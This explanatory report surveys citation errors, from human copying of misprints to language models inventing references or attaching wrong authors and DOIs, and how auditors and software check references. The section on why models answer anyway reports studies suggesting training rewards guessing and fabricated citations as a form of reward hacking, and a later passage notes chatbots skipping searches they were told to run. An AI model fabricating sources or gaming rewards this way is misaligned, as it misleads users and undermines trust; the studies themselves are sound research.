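*Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up by Simkin and Roychowdhury, applied the method to twelve well-known papers. The simple ratio of distinct to total misprints ranged from 12% to 58%. Assuming the true share was the same for all twelve, they estimated it at about 18% and concluded that authors copy 70 to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

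The weakest step in the argument is the inference that someone who copied a reference didn't read the paper, since the misprints measure only where authors got the reference. Princeton CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a blog post about the study, objects that a scientist can read a paper one day and look up its citation details elsewhere on another. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede in the follow-up that they can't rigorously prove that a copier hasn't read the paper.

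A second problem is that the database introduced some of the errors. The most common misprint gave the first page as 118 instead of 1181. Johannes Stegmann looked up five of the papers that the database recorded as containing it and reported to a mailing list in 2002 that three had printed the correct page. In their follow-up, Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 citations that the database recorded as misprinted and found that 16 were correct in the original articles, a much lower share. Even if three in five of all 78 copies of the 118 misprint were database errors, removing those errors would raise the simple estimate only from 23% to about 30%.

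Some repeated misprints came from papers with an author in common, who may have reused an old reference. Allowing for this also raises the estimated share who read the original, to 29%. Chance matters less, since even a slip with a probability of one in fifty would turn up only about four times among the 196 misprints, not 78. ORI (2003), the newsletter of the US Office of Research Integrity, mentions a physicist who thought 50% was a better estimate, which would still imply a great deal of copying.

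Earlier studies, which Simkin and Roychowdhury summarise, found the same habit without a mathematical model. In 1983 Broadus looked at 148 papers that cited both a famous book and an article whose title the book had got wrong. Thirty-four of them (23%) repeated the book's error. Hoerman and Nowicke studied seven papers that quoted a passage from another book after an earlier article had introduced three distortions into it. Six of the seven repeated all three distortions. More recently, Mindwise's *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard* describes an incorrect citation that 21 other papers copied exactly.

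### What a repeated false reference shows now

When two papers contain the same false reference, one author may have copied it from the other, or both may have taken it from a faulty database record. Since chatbots became common, it is also possible that two language models generated it separately.

Copying is still common. Xu and colleagues traced one wrong reference from a prominent paper into later ones. In their survey of researchers, 41.5% admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them. But the usual source has changed. Only 4.8% said they mostly took entries from other papers, while 72.6% relied on the cite button in Google Scholar. Many authors who have never seen each other's work can therefore end up with the same mistake.

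Google Scholar can also create a record for a false reference. Most citation databases try to match each reference to a document they already hold. When Google Scholar can't find a match, Tay explains, it may create a record from the reference alone and label it "[CITATION]". This is often useful, because the work may be a real book that exists only in print. But the record collects citations even if the work doesn't exist, so other authors find what looks like a well-cited paper. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two similar databases, don't appear to create such records.

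Tay examined one non-existent reference that had gained 43 citations. Its supposed authors had written real works on roughly the same topic. Some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, which would rule out ChatGPT as the original source, but they came from very poor outlets and Tay isn't sure the dates are right. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the work, it replied that the paper existed and linked to a web page that merely cited it. A chatbot with web search can therefore repeat a false reference that it didn't make up and that a person may have created years earlier.

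Xu and colleagues found a comparable case in a 2024 security paper, which cited a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. The article appears in Google Scholar only as a citation record, and the same group keeps citing it. The journal's archive has no such article, and the volume and page numbers don't match its 2018 issues. Xu and colleagues suspect it is an internal or restricted paper. The group may just as well have reused its own faulty entry, as some of the physicists in the misprint study probably did.

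There is less evidence that chatbots generate the same false reference separately. In Xu and colleagues' tests, models repeated their false references less consistently from one run to the next than their correct ones. This makes an exact match between two authors' chatbots less likely but still possible, especially if both used the same model and asked nearly the same question. Citation counts can also make false references look more uniform than they are. Tay suspects that loose matching sometimes groups several variants under one record, so a count of 43 may not mean 43 identical entries.

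The details two references share help to separate these explanations. Two models could easily produce the same generic title, but if the references also share an odd misspelling and the same wrong volume and page numbers, a common source is much more likely, because each detail would otherwise have to match by coincidence. The next step is to look for that source in older papers and in the records that cite buttons return. The wrong AugMix title in a new paper, for example, is almost no evidence of AI use, since anyone who clicked the cite button could have got it.

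## What errors do language models make in references, and why?

Language models invent whole works, and they also attach the wrong co-authors, journal or DOI to real ones. Which mistake a model makes depends largely on whether it has only what it retained from training, or also has search results or a finished reference to reformat.

### Writing a reference from memory

Naddaf and Quill print a false reference that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated for a 2025 study. The cited article doesn't exist, but almost every part of the reference resembles something real.

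| Field | What the model wrote | What is real about it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel, J. R. Weisz | Schleider has published on single-session treatments for teenagers, and the other two have published with Schleider |
| Year | 2022 | Fits the volume number |
| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions | Shares words with the authors' real titles |
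| Journal | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* | A real journal |
| Volume and pages | 18, 351–378 | Plausible for that year and volume |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | Leads nowhere, but begins like the journal's other DOIs |

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the request and what it has written so far, and usually picks a probable one.

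Nobody recorded the probabilities behind this reference, but the model could have arrived at it as follows. In a text about brief treatments for mental health, "Schleider" is a likely first author. After "Schleider", the names of Schleider's co-authors become likely. The topic and the authors suggest a title, and "current status and future directions" is a stock ending for the title of a review article. Such a title suits a journal of reviews. The journal publishes one volume a year, so an article from 2022 would be in volume 18.

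The page numbers and the DOI are harder to get right. Nothing else in a reference indicates an article's first page, so the model may give any plausible range. The DOI starts with a part shared by the journal's articles and ends with twelve digits that identify a single article. The model got the shared part right and filled in the rest with digits in the correct format.

None of these steps checks whether the whole combination exists. Once the model has written a title that belongs to no article, no choice of journal or pages can make the reference correct. But the same process produces a correct reference when that reference appears often enough in the training text, because the true details are then the most likely ones. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the titles that models gave most consistently across runs were those of famous papers, such as "U-Net" in computer vision.

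The Schleider reference was one of 176 references in six literature reviews that GPT-4o wrote about mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the references matched no real work, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often in the DOI.

### Facts that appear only once in training

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, are hard for any model to predict because nothing else implies them. Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage is at least roughly the proportion of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

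The argument relies on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notes. By Turing's estimate, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species that isn't in the notes.

Birthdays work the same way. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthday the text never gave. If a model predicts text accurately, about 20% of the birthday statements it generates will also concern such people. The model cannot tell which of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

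Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once, *E* is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and *N* is the number of training statements. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur in real text, just as it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

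If there are 100 million birthday statements, *s* is 20% and calibration is perfect, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the formula gives no minimum.

The proof also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, which would probably raise the error rate. The most important condition is that the model is calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated, because real text rarely consists of that answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers can train a chatbot further so that it declines to answer.

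This result probably doesn't explain invented references. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai and Vempala (2023) note that publications usually appear many times in training text because other papers, CVs and indexes list them. They conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles, and suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model must store much more than references. A later analysis, *Innovation* (2026), notes that one version of the earlier result sets no minimum hallucination rate once the training text is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

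Many reference lists shorten the authors to "et al." and leave out the DOI. An article's title could therefore appear 50 times in the training text while its full author list appears only once or twice. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why models so often give a real title with the wrong co-authors. It may apply better to some fields than to others.

### Why models answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain after further training to the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Developers who tune a model to score well on such tests will teach it to guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If the penalty is nine points,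 guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) looked for this effect in references by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to base models and to versions of the same models after further training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% in the base models and 56.7% in the further-trained models. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

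These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but they don't prove it. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most on questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Naboulsi also acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that further training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply references when asked, whether or not they can recall any.

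How a user phrases the request matters in chatbots too. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic documents. Invalid references were more common when the prompt demanded citations more strictly. Without such demands, the systems more often made unsupported claims. An author who tells a chatbot that every sentence needs a source may therefore get more false references than one who doesn't.

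### How often models invent the whole work

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, all but one from 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could extract, half were invalid, meaning that no real title was at least 90% similar to theirs. The rate was 14% for a DeepSeek model, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and found an innocent explanation for only eight, such as a source that wasn't a paper.

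This test compared only titles, so a reference with the right title and five wrong authors counted as valid. The figures measure how often models invented a work, or at least its title, and leave out many other errors.

The share of invalid references rose steadily with their stated publication year, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. One likely reason is that recent papers have had little time to appear in other reference lists, and some came out after a model's training had ended. But a model also invents the year of a made-up paper, and if it tends to choose a recent one, recent years will have a high invalid rate even if the model recalls real recent papers fairly well.

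The share of invalid references also varied widely by subject, averaging 29% in research on language processing and 80% in research on digital libraries. In one area, all of the Grok model's references were invalid, and most combined details from example papers in the prompt.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55% of the 24,518 responses, the title matched nothing in four large indexes. The rate ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Claude's rate was low partly because it declined to give a reference in 52% of its responses. Of the references it did give,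 21% were unmatched. Most other models almost never declined.

In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was a false one that Topaz and colleagues had found in a published paper, so they could test whether models would generate it again. The new titles bore little resemblance to the published ones, and the identifiers almost never matched. This is further evidence that two chatbots seldom generate the same false reference independently.

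### Which fields go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, examined each field of a reference separately. They had nine models write roughly 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory, then checked them against the OpenAlex database and, in doubtful cases, web search results. The first column below gives the range across the nine models when asked for 15 references at once. The second column comes from Topaz and colleagues and covers only references whose title and identifier both led to the same real paper.

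| Field | Nine small models: correct, out of all references | 26 models: correct, where the paper was identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 3–13% | 52% |
| Journal or conference | 13–39% | 97% |
| Title | 11–40% | Correct by definition |
| Year | 22–41% | 96% |
| DOI | 6–54% | Not measured separately |
| Every field checked | 0.4–8% | 48% |

The first column shows how badly small, freely downloadable models do, but it is little guide to how the leading chatbots perform. In both columns, authors are the least accurate of the fields that can be compared. Chen and colleagues report that the conference or journal was the next least accurate, followed by title and year, which were about equal. Most of their models followed this order, but one gave the right conference or journal slightly more often than the right title.

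The DOI figures are harder to interpret. One model gave the right DOI in 54% of its references but the right title in only 40%. Chen and colleagues think this model had memorised an unusual number of DOIs. However, their software looked up a reference by its DOI whenever there was one, and it isn't clear that every DOI marked correct belonged to the work named in the title.

Author lists are hard to get right partly because they are long, and one wrong name makes the whole list wrong. A paper's topic also predicts a prominent first author better than it predicts the coauthors. Topaz and colleagues found that when a model identified a real paper but got the authors wrong, it typically kept the correct first author and invented the rest.

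Models don't always get the first author right. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) examined 641 references that models from mid-2025 supplied for literature reviews. Only 3% were to works that don't exist, but 64% (408) gave wrong details for a real paper, including the wrong first author in 306 cases. The models included ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which searches the web over many steps. A false reference can therefore list the right first author with invented co-authors, or the wrong first author on a real paper.

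Models also do worse as a reference list gets longer. In Chen and colleagues' test, accuracy was highest for the first two references and then fell sharply, probably because the model gave the best-known papers first. Citation style made no measurable difference.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from one model's internal activity whether a particular field was wrong. A classifier trained on titles predicted title errors well but author errors hardly better than chance, and the same pattern held for the other fields. When the researchers suppressed a small set of artificial neurons linked to errors in a field, the model became more accurate. These results suggest that errors in different fields occur fairly independently, as one would expect from a system that produces so many hybrid references.

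A language model can give a correct title with the identifier of a paper from a different discipline. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, one model gave the exact title of a paper about fat tissue and the heart with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

### When the model can search

A chatbot with web search adds the text of the pages it finds to its prompt before it answers. It can then copy a reference instead of recalling one. But it still writes by predicting tokens, so it can mix details from different pages or fill gaps from memory.

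In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten search-equipped systems cited. Real pages often disappear, so they looked up each address that didn't work in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy.

By that measure, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep research mode had the highest rate and cited an average of 113 addresses per question. Rao and colleagues suspect that such systems blend the patterns of several real addresses into a new one. OpenAI's deep research system had a 10% share of dead links, similar to some of the others, but most of those pages had once existed. The rates of invented addresses may be somewhat too high, because the archive doesn't have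 a copy of every page. When three newer models could use a program that checks addresses, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%.

A reference with a working web address can still contain errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers. With web search switched on, the models were asked to write a complete entry for each paper in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries had no errors.

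Most of the errors were omissions. About 10% of all fields were missing, often the issue number or the DOI, while only 1.8% were invented. Another 1.0% came from a different paper or the wrong version of the same one. Some entries gave a preprint instead of the conference paper, or confused two related journals, such as *Physical Review A* and *Physical Review Letters*. Sometimes the authors, venue and year were all wrong because the model had described another paper.

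Search helped much less with new papers. The models got 93% of fields right for famous papers but only 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026, whose page numbers were right only 41% of the time. This gap suggests that the models drew on memory as well as search results, but well-known papers are also easier to find online, which may explain part of it.

In the main test, the first author's name was right in 91% of entries. This overstates how accurately the models list authors, because the request had already given that name and the test checked no others. When Rao and Callison-Burch checked every surname, accuracy fell to 80%. Of the additional failures, a third were shortened author lists, about a quarter were differences in how the names were written, and fewer than a quarter had substantially different people.

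Newer chatbots did better on an easier task. For *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026 for clinical studies on 20 medical questions, with web search available. Of the 7,676 citations they matched to real studies, 3.0% had an error in the details. The rate was 5.9% for Claude, 1.5% for ChatGPT and 0.2% for Gemini. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, led to no real publication. The researchers didn't ask for complete references, so a chatbot that gave only a study's name and a link had few details to get wrong.

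### How a preprint came to be cited as a *Nature* article

A reference can give false details for a real work. The dental article mentioned at the start, which was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices, cited a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac as a *Nature* paper. Cabanac had posted the preprint in 2021 and never published it in a journal. He learned of the citation from a Google Scholar alert in early 2026.

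The way models write would explain the false journal and DOI. Most references in a medical article name a journal, so a model that has begun a reference in that format is likely to put a journal after the title, even if the paper never appeared in one. *Nature* is a likely choice because other works cite it often. Once the model has written "*Nature*", it is more likely to write a DOI that looks like one of that journal's than the preprint's own.

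The link to ChatGPT comes from Brett Duane, the co-author who attributed the reference to a language model's suggestion, not from this explanation. Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had checked them all, and that this one had slipped in by accident during drafting. Duane's account is good evidence that a model was involved, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT supplied all the false details at once or some appeared later, while the authors were revising. In March the journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint.

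### Formatting and polishing

A model that only reformats a reference should make fewer mistakes, since it can copy most of the details from its prompt. It can still go wrong when the new style requires details that the original lacks. If an author pastes in "Schleider JL, et al." and asks for a style that lists every author, a model without search can only recall or invent the missing names. The same applies to a missing DOI, or to initials that it has to expand into full first names.

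Researchers have measured how well models preserve correct details from a reliable record much less than they have measured recall. The nearest test is a second experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch, in which a program fetched a paper's official record and the model then revised its own entry to match. The share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision made things worse in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when the model searched and revised in a single step. The researchers had built much of their answer key with the same program, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it was. Still, the results suggest that models usually, but not always, preserve correct details when a reliable record is available.

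Otherwise the evidence comes from individual cases, such as a reference in the lawsuit *Concord v. Anthropic* that lawyers said a model had altered while formatting it. Chris Graf, who is responsible for research integrity at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how a problem arose, for example through a translation tool, and that the publisher had corrected their papers. Translation damages references especially easily because a tool that translates a whole manuscript may also translate the titles in the reference list, and a reader who searches for a translated title may find nothing.

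Polishing carries a similar risk because it often covers an entire document, and a request for clearer text doesn't exclude the references. The model may reword a title as it would any other phrase, since a smoother wording may be more probable than the original. The author may review the changes to the argument and never look at the reference list.

### Are the errors becoming more like human ones?

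Early chatbots often invented whole works. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder that found that 55% of references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they can't be combined with later ones to show a trend because the tasks were different. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 35% of responses from the five models first released in 2026 were unmatched. That rate is higher than GPT-4's, but supplying one missing reference for a specific claim is probably harder than choosing which papers to cite.

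Comparisons within a single test are more useful. When Topaz and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6, both identified a real paper in about 77% of their responses. Among those references, Sonnet 4.5 listed the authors correctly in 29% and Opus 4.6 in 79%. Models that identify real papers equally often can therefore differ widely in how accurately they describe them. Topaz and colleagues caution that newer models may do better partly because their training text is more recent.

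For models released since July 2026, the nearest evidence concerns laws rather than scholarly works. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited existed. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and the small model Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53%. Statutes are an easier test than journal articles because their sections are numbered in order, so a wrong number may still belong to a real section. Still, the results show that the best models can now cite from memory with almost no invented entries, at least in a limited body of law.

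The gap between the best and the cheapest models matters because many people use the cheap ones. Liu and colleagues concluded in their work on court filings, discussed earlier, that free and low-cost models are probably not improving at legal citations. So invented works will keep appearing even if the best models stop producing them.

Models' errors are becoming more like human ones mainly when the models can search. With search, they may omit an issue number, shorten an author list or cite a preprint in place of the published version, errors that could easily come from a tired author or a reference manager. When citing from memory, the better models name more real papers but still replace some of the co-authors with other people. That is a much larger mistake than the misspellings and wrong initials that auditors usually describe in human references. Some models also decline to give a reference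 more often, which avoids adding a false one.

### Errors by way of use

| Way of use | What the model works from | Typical errors | How well measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Training alone | Non-existent works, real papers with invented co-authors, DOIs that lead nowhere or to another paper | Well, in computer science and biomedicine, for models released up to May 2026 |
| Search | Training and the pages it finds | Missing fields, shortened author lists, the wrong version of a paper, invented web addresses | Fairly well, though rates vary greatly with the task |
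| Formatting | A reference that the author supplies | Added or changed authors, titles and DOIs, especially where the original is incomplete | Poorly: one related experiment and individual cases |
| Polishing or translating | A whole draft | Reworded or translated titles, changed DOIs, added references | Hardly at all: accounts from authors, researchers and publishers |

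## How can one establish that a cited work does not exist?

Nobody can search everything ever published, so the conclusion that a work doesn't exist always rests on failed searches. A failed search is strong evidence only if it would probably have found a real work. If a database lists 99% of a journal's articles, a search for a real article fails 1% of the time and a search for a non-existent one always fails, so failure is 100 times as probable if the article doesn't exist. If a database lists only 40% of a country's doctoral theses, failure is less than twice as probable if the thesis doesn't exist.

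It makes sense to establish whether a cited work exists before asking what produced the reference, because most references that software flags as suspicious are to real works.

### Checking one reference by hand

Naddaf and Quill describe how *Nature*'s news team checked suspicious references. The team followed each reference's link or DOI, then searched the web, then looked in the cited journal's archives. A fuller procedure has seven steps, starting with the quickest.

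1. Read the reference in the original PDF, not in a database or a checking program's report. Denny and colleagues found that the publisher's data had turned the author "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".
2. Open the DOI or other identifier, and compare the title and authors on the page with those in the reference. A DOI that leads nowhere may only have a typing error. One that leads to a different work shows that the DOI is wrong, but the cited work may still exist.
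3. Search several databases, first for the title and then for the authors and venue. Xu and colleagues found no match for "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR" in Google Scholar or in DBLP, a computer science database. A longer search turned up a paper by the same two authors at the same conference, with most of the abbreviations spelled out and a long subtitle. For a book, try library catalogues. A bare "[CITATION]" record in Google Scholar doesn't count as a match.
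4. Open the cited volume at the cited pages. One reference in Denny and colleagues' study gave pages 974–980 of a conference's 2023 proceedings, where no paper starts on page 974. The title, however, belonged to a real paper at that conference, by other authors. It is therefore worth reading the whole table of contents, and those of the years before and after.
5. Check earlier versions of preprints, because authors often change their titles. The preprint server arXiv reports only the latest title to programs that query it, so İlter also compared references with the title of the first version.
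6. Search in the original language. The reference may translate a title that a library lists only in Chinese or Portuguese, and the authors' names may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.
7. Ask the citing author for a copy. The people credited with the work can also help, since they should know whether they wrote it. A copy settles the matter. Failure to produce one proves less, because the author may have lost it or may have taken the reference from another paper's list.

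If all of this fails for an article in a well-indexed journal, it is reasonable to call the reference non-existent. For an old report or an unpublished thesis, one can often conclude only that it was not found. İlter's audit also had a separate category for references that could not be checked, for example because a database had failed to respond, which kept them from being counted as missing papers.

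### How software looks for a match

Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to check 2,530 references for Xu and colleagues. Anyone who audits thousands of papers therefore has to let software do most of the searching.

The software first divides each reference into fields such as authors, title and venue. This step often goes wrong. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, report that GROBID, a widely used extraction program, sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a paper with 50 because it failed to follow a list that ran over several pages. They had to use a second program to mark out the reference list.

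Next, the software searches databases for the title and scores how closely each result matches. The usual formula is:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer title)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the formula uses the smallest number of edits that turns one title into the other. The free checking program presented in *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) first converts both titles to lower case and removes punctuation, so that differences in style don't count. One wrong letter in a 77-character title gives a similarity of 0.99. The wrong AugMix title discussed earlier leaves out two words and adds three, so it scores a little under 0.6, although the paper is real.

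Finally, the software compares the best score with a threshold, which Xu et al. and Sakai et al. both set at 0.9. This threshold allows fewer wrong characters in short titles. A 77-character title can have seven and still score above 0.9, but a 30-character title can have only two.

To justify their threshold, Xu and colleagues plotted the scores of references from published papers against those of references that language models generated. Only 0.4% of the published references scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3% of the generated ones. Most of the generated references that scored above 0.9 were to real works rather than inventions the threshold had missed, and when the researchers checked 400 of them by hand, they found no invalid ones.

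Better extraction and more databases greatly reduce the number of unmatched references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) initially failed to match 4.9% of the references in a very large collection of papers. Removing entries that weren't academic works lowered this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again lowered it to 1.54%. Missing works therefore did not cause about two thirds of the initial failures.

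They then searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if several papers had cited a work with the same title. This rule correctly accepts real works that the databases don't list, but it would also accept Elsevier's widely cited sample reference, discussed earlier.

### What people found when they checked the flags

Several teams have hand-checked the references or papers their software flagged. The table gives the results, though the teams used different definitions. For instance, Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as false if the closest real paper differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the venue.

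| Study | What people checked | Confirmed as false or wrong | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 | 1,301 valid, 490 websites, code and other non-academic sources |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers with at least one flag | 295 papers | No false reference confirmed |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 | Works that a search found, or references without provably false details |
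| İlter | 326 references | 13 | 230 real works, 79 web pages, reports and similar sources, 4 unresolved |
| Naddaf and Quill | The 100 most suspicious of some 4,000 publications | 65 publications | 22 sound, 13 unclear |

In the first four studies, most flags were wrong, mainly because false references are rare. Suppose 50 of 100,000 references are false, and a program flags all of them along with 0.1% of the real ones. It will flag about 150 references, and two thirds of them will be real.

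When Xu and colleagues tested references generated by language models, half of them false, 98% of the flags they checked were right. In published papers, only 29% were. A checker's advertised accuracy on chatbot output is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a journal's submissions.

The *Nature* audit has a much higher success rate because it looked only at the worst cases. The company Grounded AI ranked the publications by the number of serious problems in their references and by how closely those problems resembled those in 20,000 papers it had generated with AI. Even so, nearly a quarter of the top 100 were sound. Some journals format references in ways the tool didn't recognise. The 13 unclear cases included references to regional journals in languages other than English, and mismatches that looked like plausible human errors. The 65 confirmed publications are the basis for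 the *Nature* estimate mentioned at the start.

Several flags in one paper are much stronger evidence than a single flag. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a false reference in 5% of the papers with one flag, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. They explain that extraction errors rarely happen several times in a row.

These hand checks provide little evidence about the false references that software misses. Xu and colleagues looked up 400 published references that had passed and found nothing wrong. But a sample of that size could contain no false references even if 0.7% of those that passed were false, or more than 15,000 in their collection. In İlter's audit, the automated search at first classed only five of the 13 false references as possible fabrications. It found partial matches for the other eight because their titles resembled those of real works.

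### Can a chatbot do the checking?

Xu and colleagues also asked 13 language models to judge 100 references, half of them valid and half invalid. On average the models got 38 right, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing. GPT-5 got 36 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 27. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did best with 56, but only because it called nearly every reference invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

These models came out between December 2024 and September 2025. The researchers reached them through an intermediary service with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on, but warn that those settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The choice of references may also have made the task unusually hard. A model that relies on memory is likely to accept a slightly wrong title for a famous paper, like the AugMix one. The 38% figure is therefore a good reason not to trust a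 model that checks references from memory, but it doesn't reliably show how chatbots perform when they do search.

Newer models have done better, though their results vary widely with the test. In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 rejected none of the 3,586 real references in a set built from clean database entries, but it wrongly rejected 1,379 of the 2,889 real references (48%) in a second set taken from real manuscripts and online records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, wrongly rejecting 94% of real references in the clean set and 26% in the other. When the researchers observed such models working, the models didn't reliably search even when told to.

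Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a reference-checking program called CiteTracer. A model first extracts the fields from an image of each reference. The program then searches its own records, any links in the reference, eight academic databases and finally the open web, stopping as soon as it can confirm the reference. It compares the fields using fixed rules where possible and a language model where the rules aren't enough. Difficult cases go to one of three specialised judges, which are language models with different instructions.

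CiteTracer can label a reference "real", "hallucinated" or "potential". "Potential" is for cases a person should check, such as a nickname in place of an author's full name, a blog post, or a page range that no database can confirm. "Hallucinated" covers any provably wrong field, even a year that is off by one, so the label doesn't show whether a person or a machine made the error.

Li and colleagues tested the program on 2,450 references that they had made from real database entries, many by altering a single field. It gave the right label to 97.6% when it received the references as structured data, and to 96.1% of those it had to read from PDFs. They gave the same references to three chatbots. The results for PDFs were:

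| System | Real references labelled "hallucinated" | False references labelled "hallucinated" |
|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | 6.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 90.0% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 57.8% |

CiteTracer caught nearly every false reference, but at its error rate it would wrongly flag nearly three references in a correct list of 40. When given structured data instead of a PDF, it mislabelled only 3.3% of the real references, so about half of the wrong flags came from reading the PDF.

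Li and colleagues also tried CiteTracer on 957 false references from papers that two conferences had rejected, and it labelled 97.1% of them "hallucinated". Every reference in that test was false, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how often CiteTracer would wrongly flag genuine references in real submissions. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) has the same limitation, since its program was tested on 100 known false references from NeurIPS 2025, of which it flagged 94.

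A small test by Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, did include real references. They ran five free programs on three documents with 71 correct references and 33 faulty ones. The programs wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the correct references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 correct ones, while HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 correct ones but missed 15 faulty ones. The program with 53 wrong flags was designed for the layout of one family of conferences, so it may be unfair to judge it on other documents. Three documents are too few to give a reliable error rate for any of the five programs, but Badalova and Mayr are right to conclude that no program's result should be treated as final.

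### Real works that software fails to find

Some authors are more likely than others to have real references flagged as nonexistent. Abbonato notes that Crossref, which lists works with DOIs, may lack preprints, regional journals and older publications, and that Semantic Scholar is strongest in computer science and biomedicine. Books, theses and government reports often have no DOI. Zhao and colleagues say that their method can fail on specialised venues and heavily mathematical papers, and that it works poorly in fields where references leave out the title.

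Reports are hard to check even when a database lists them, because authors cite them in many ways. Of the 828 apparent author errors that Denny and colleagues examined, 150 involved reports by working groups and similar bodies, many of them with shortened or missing author lists.

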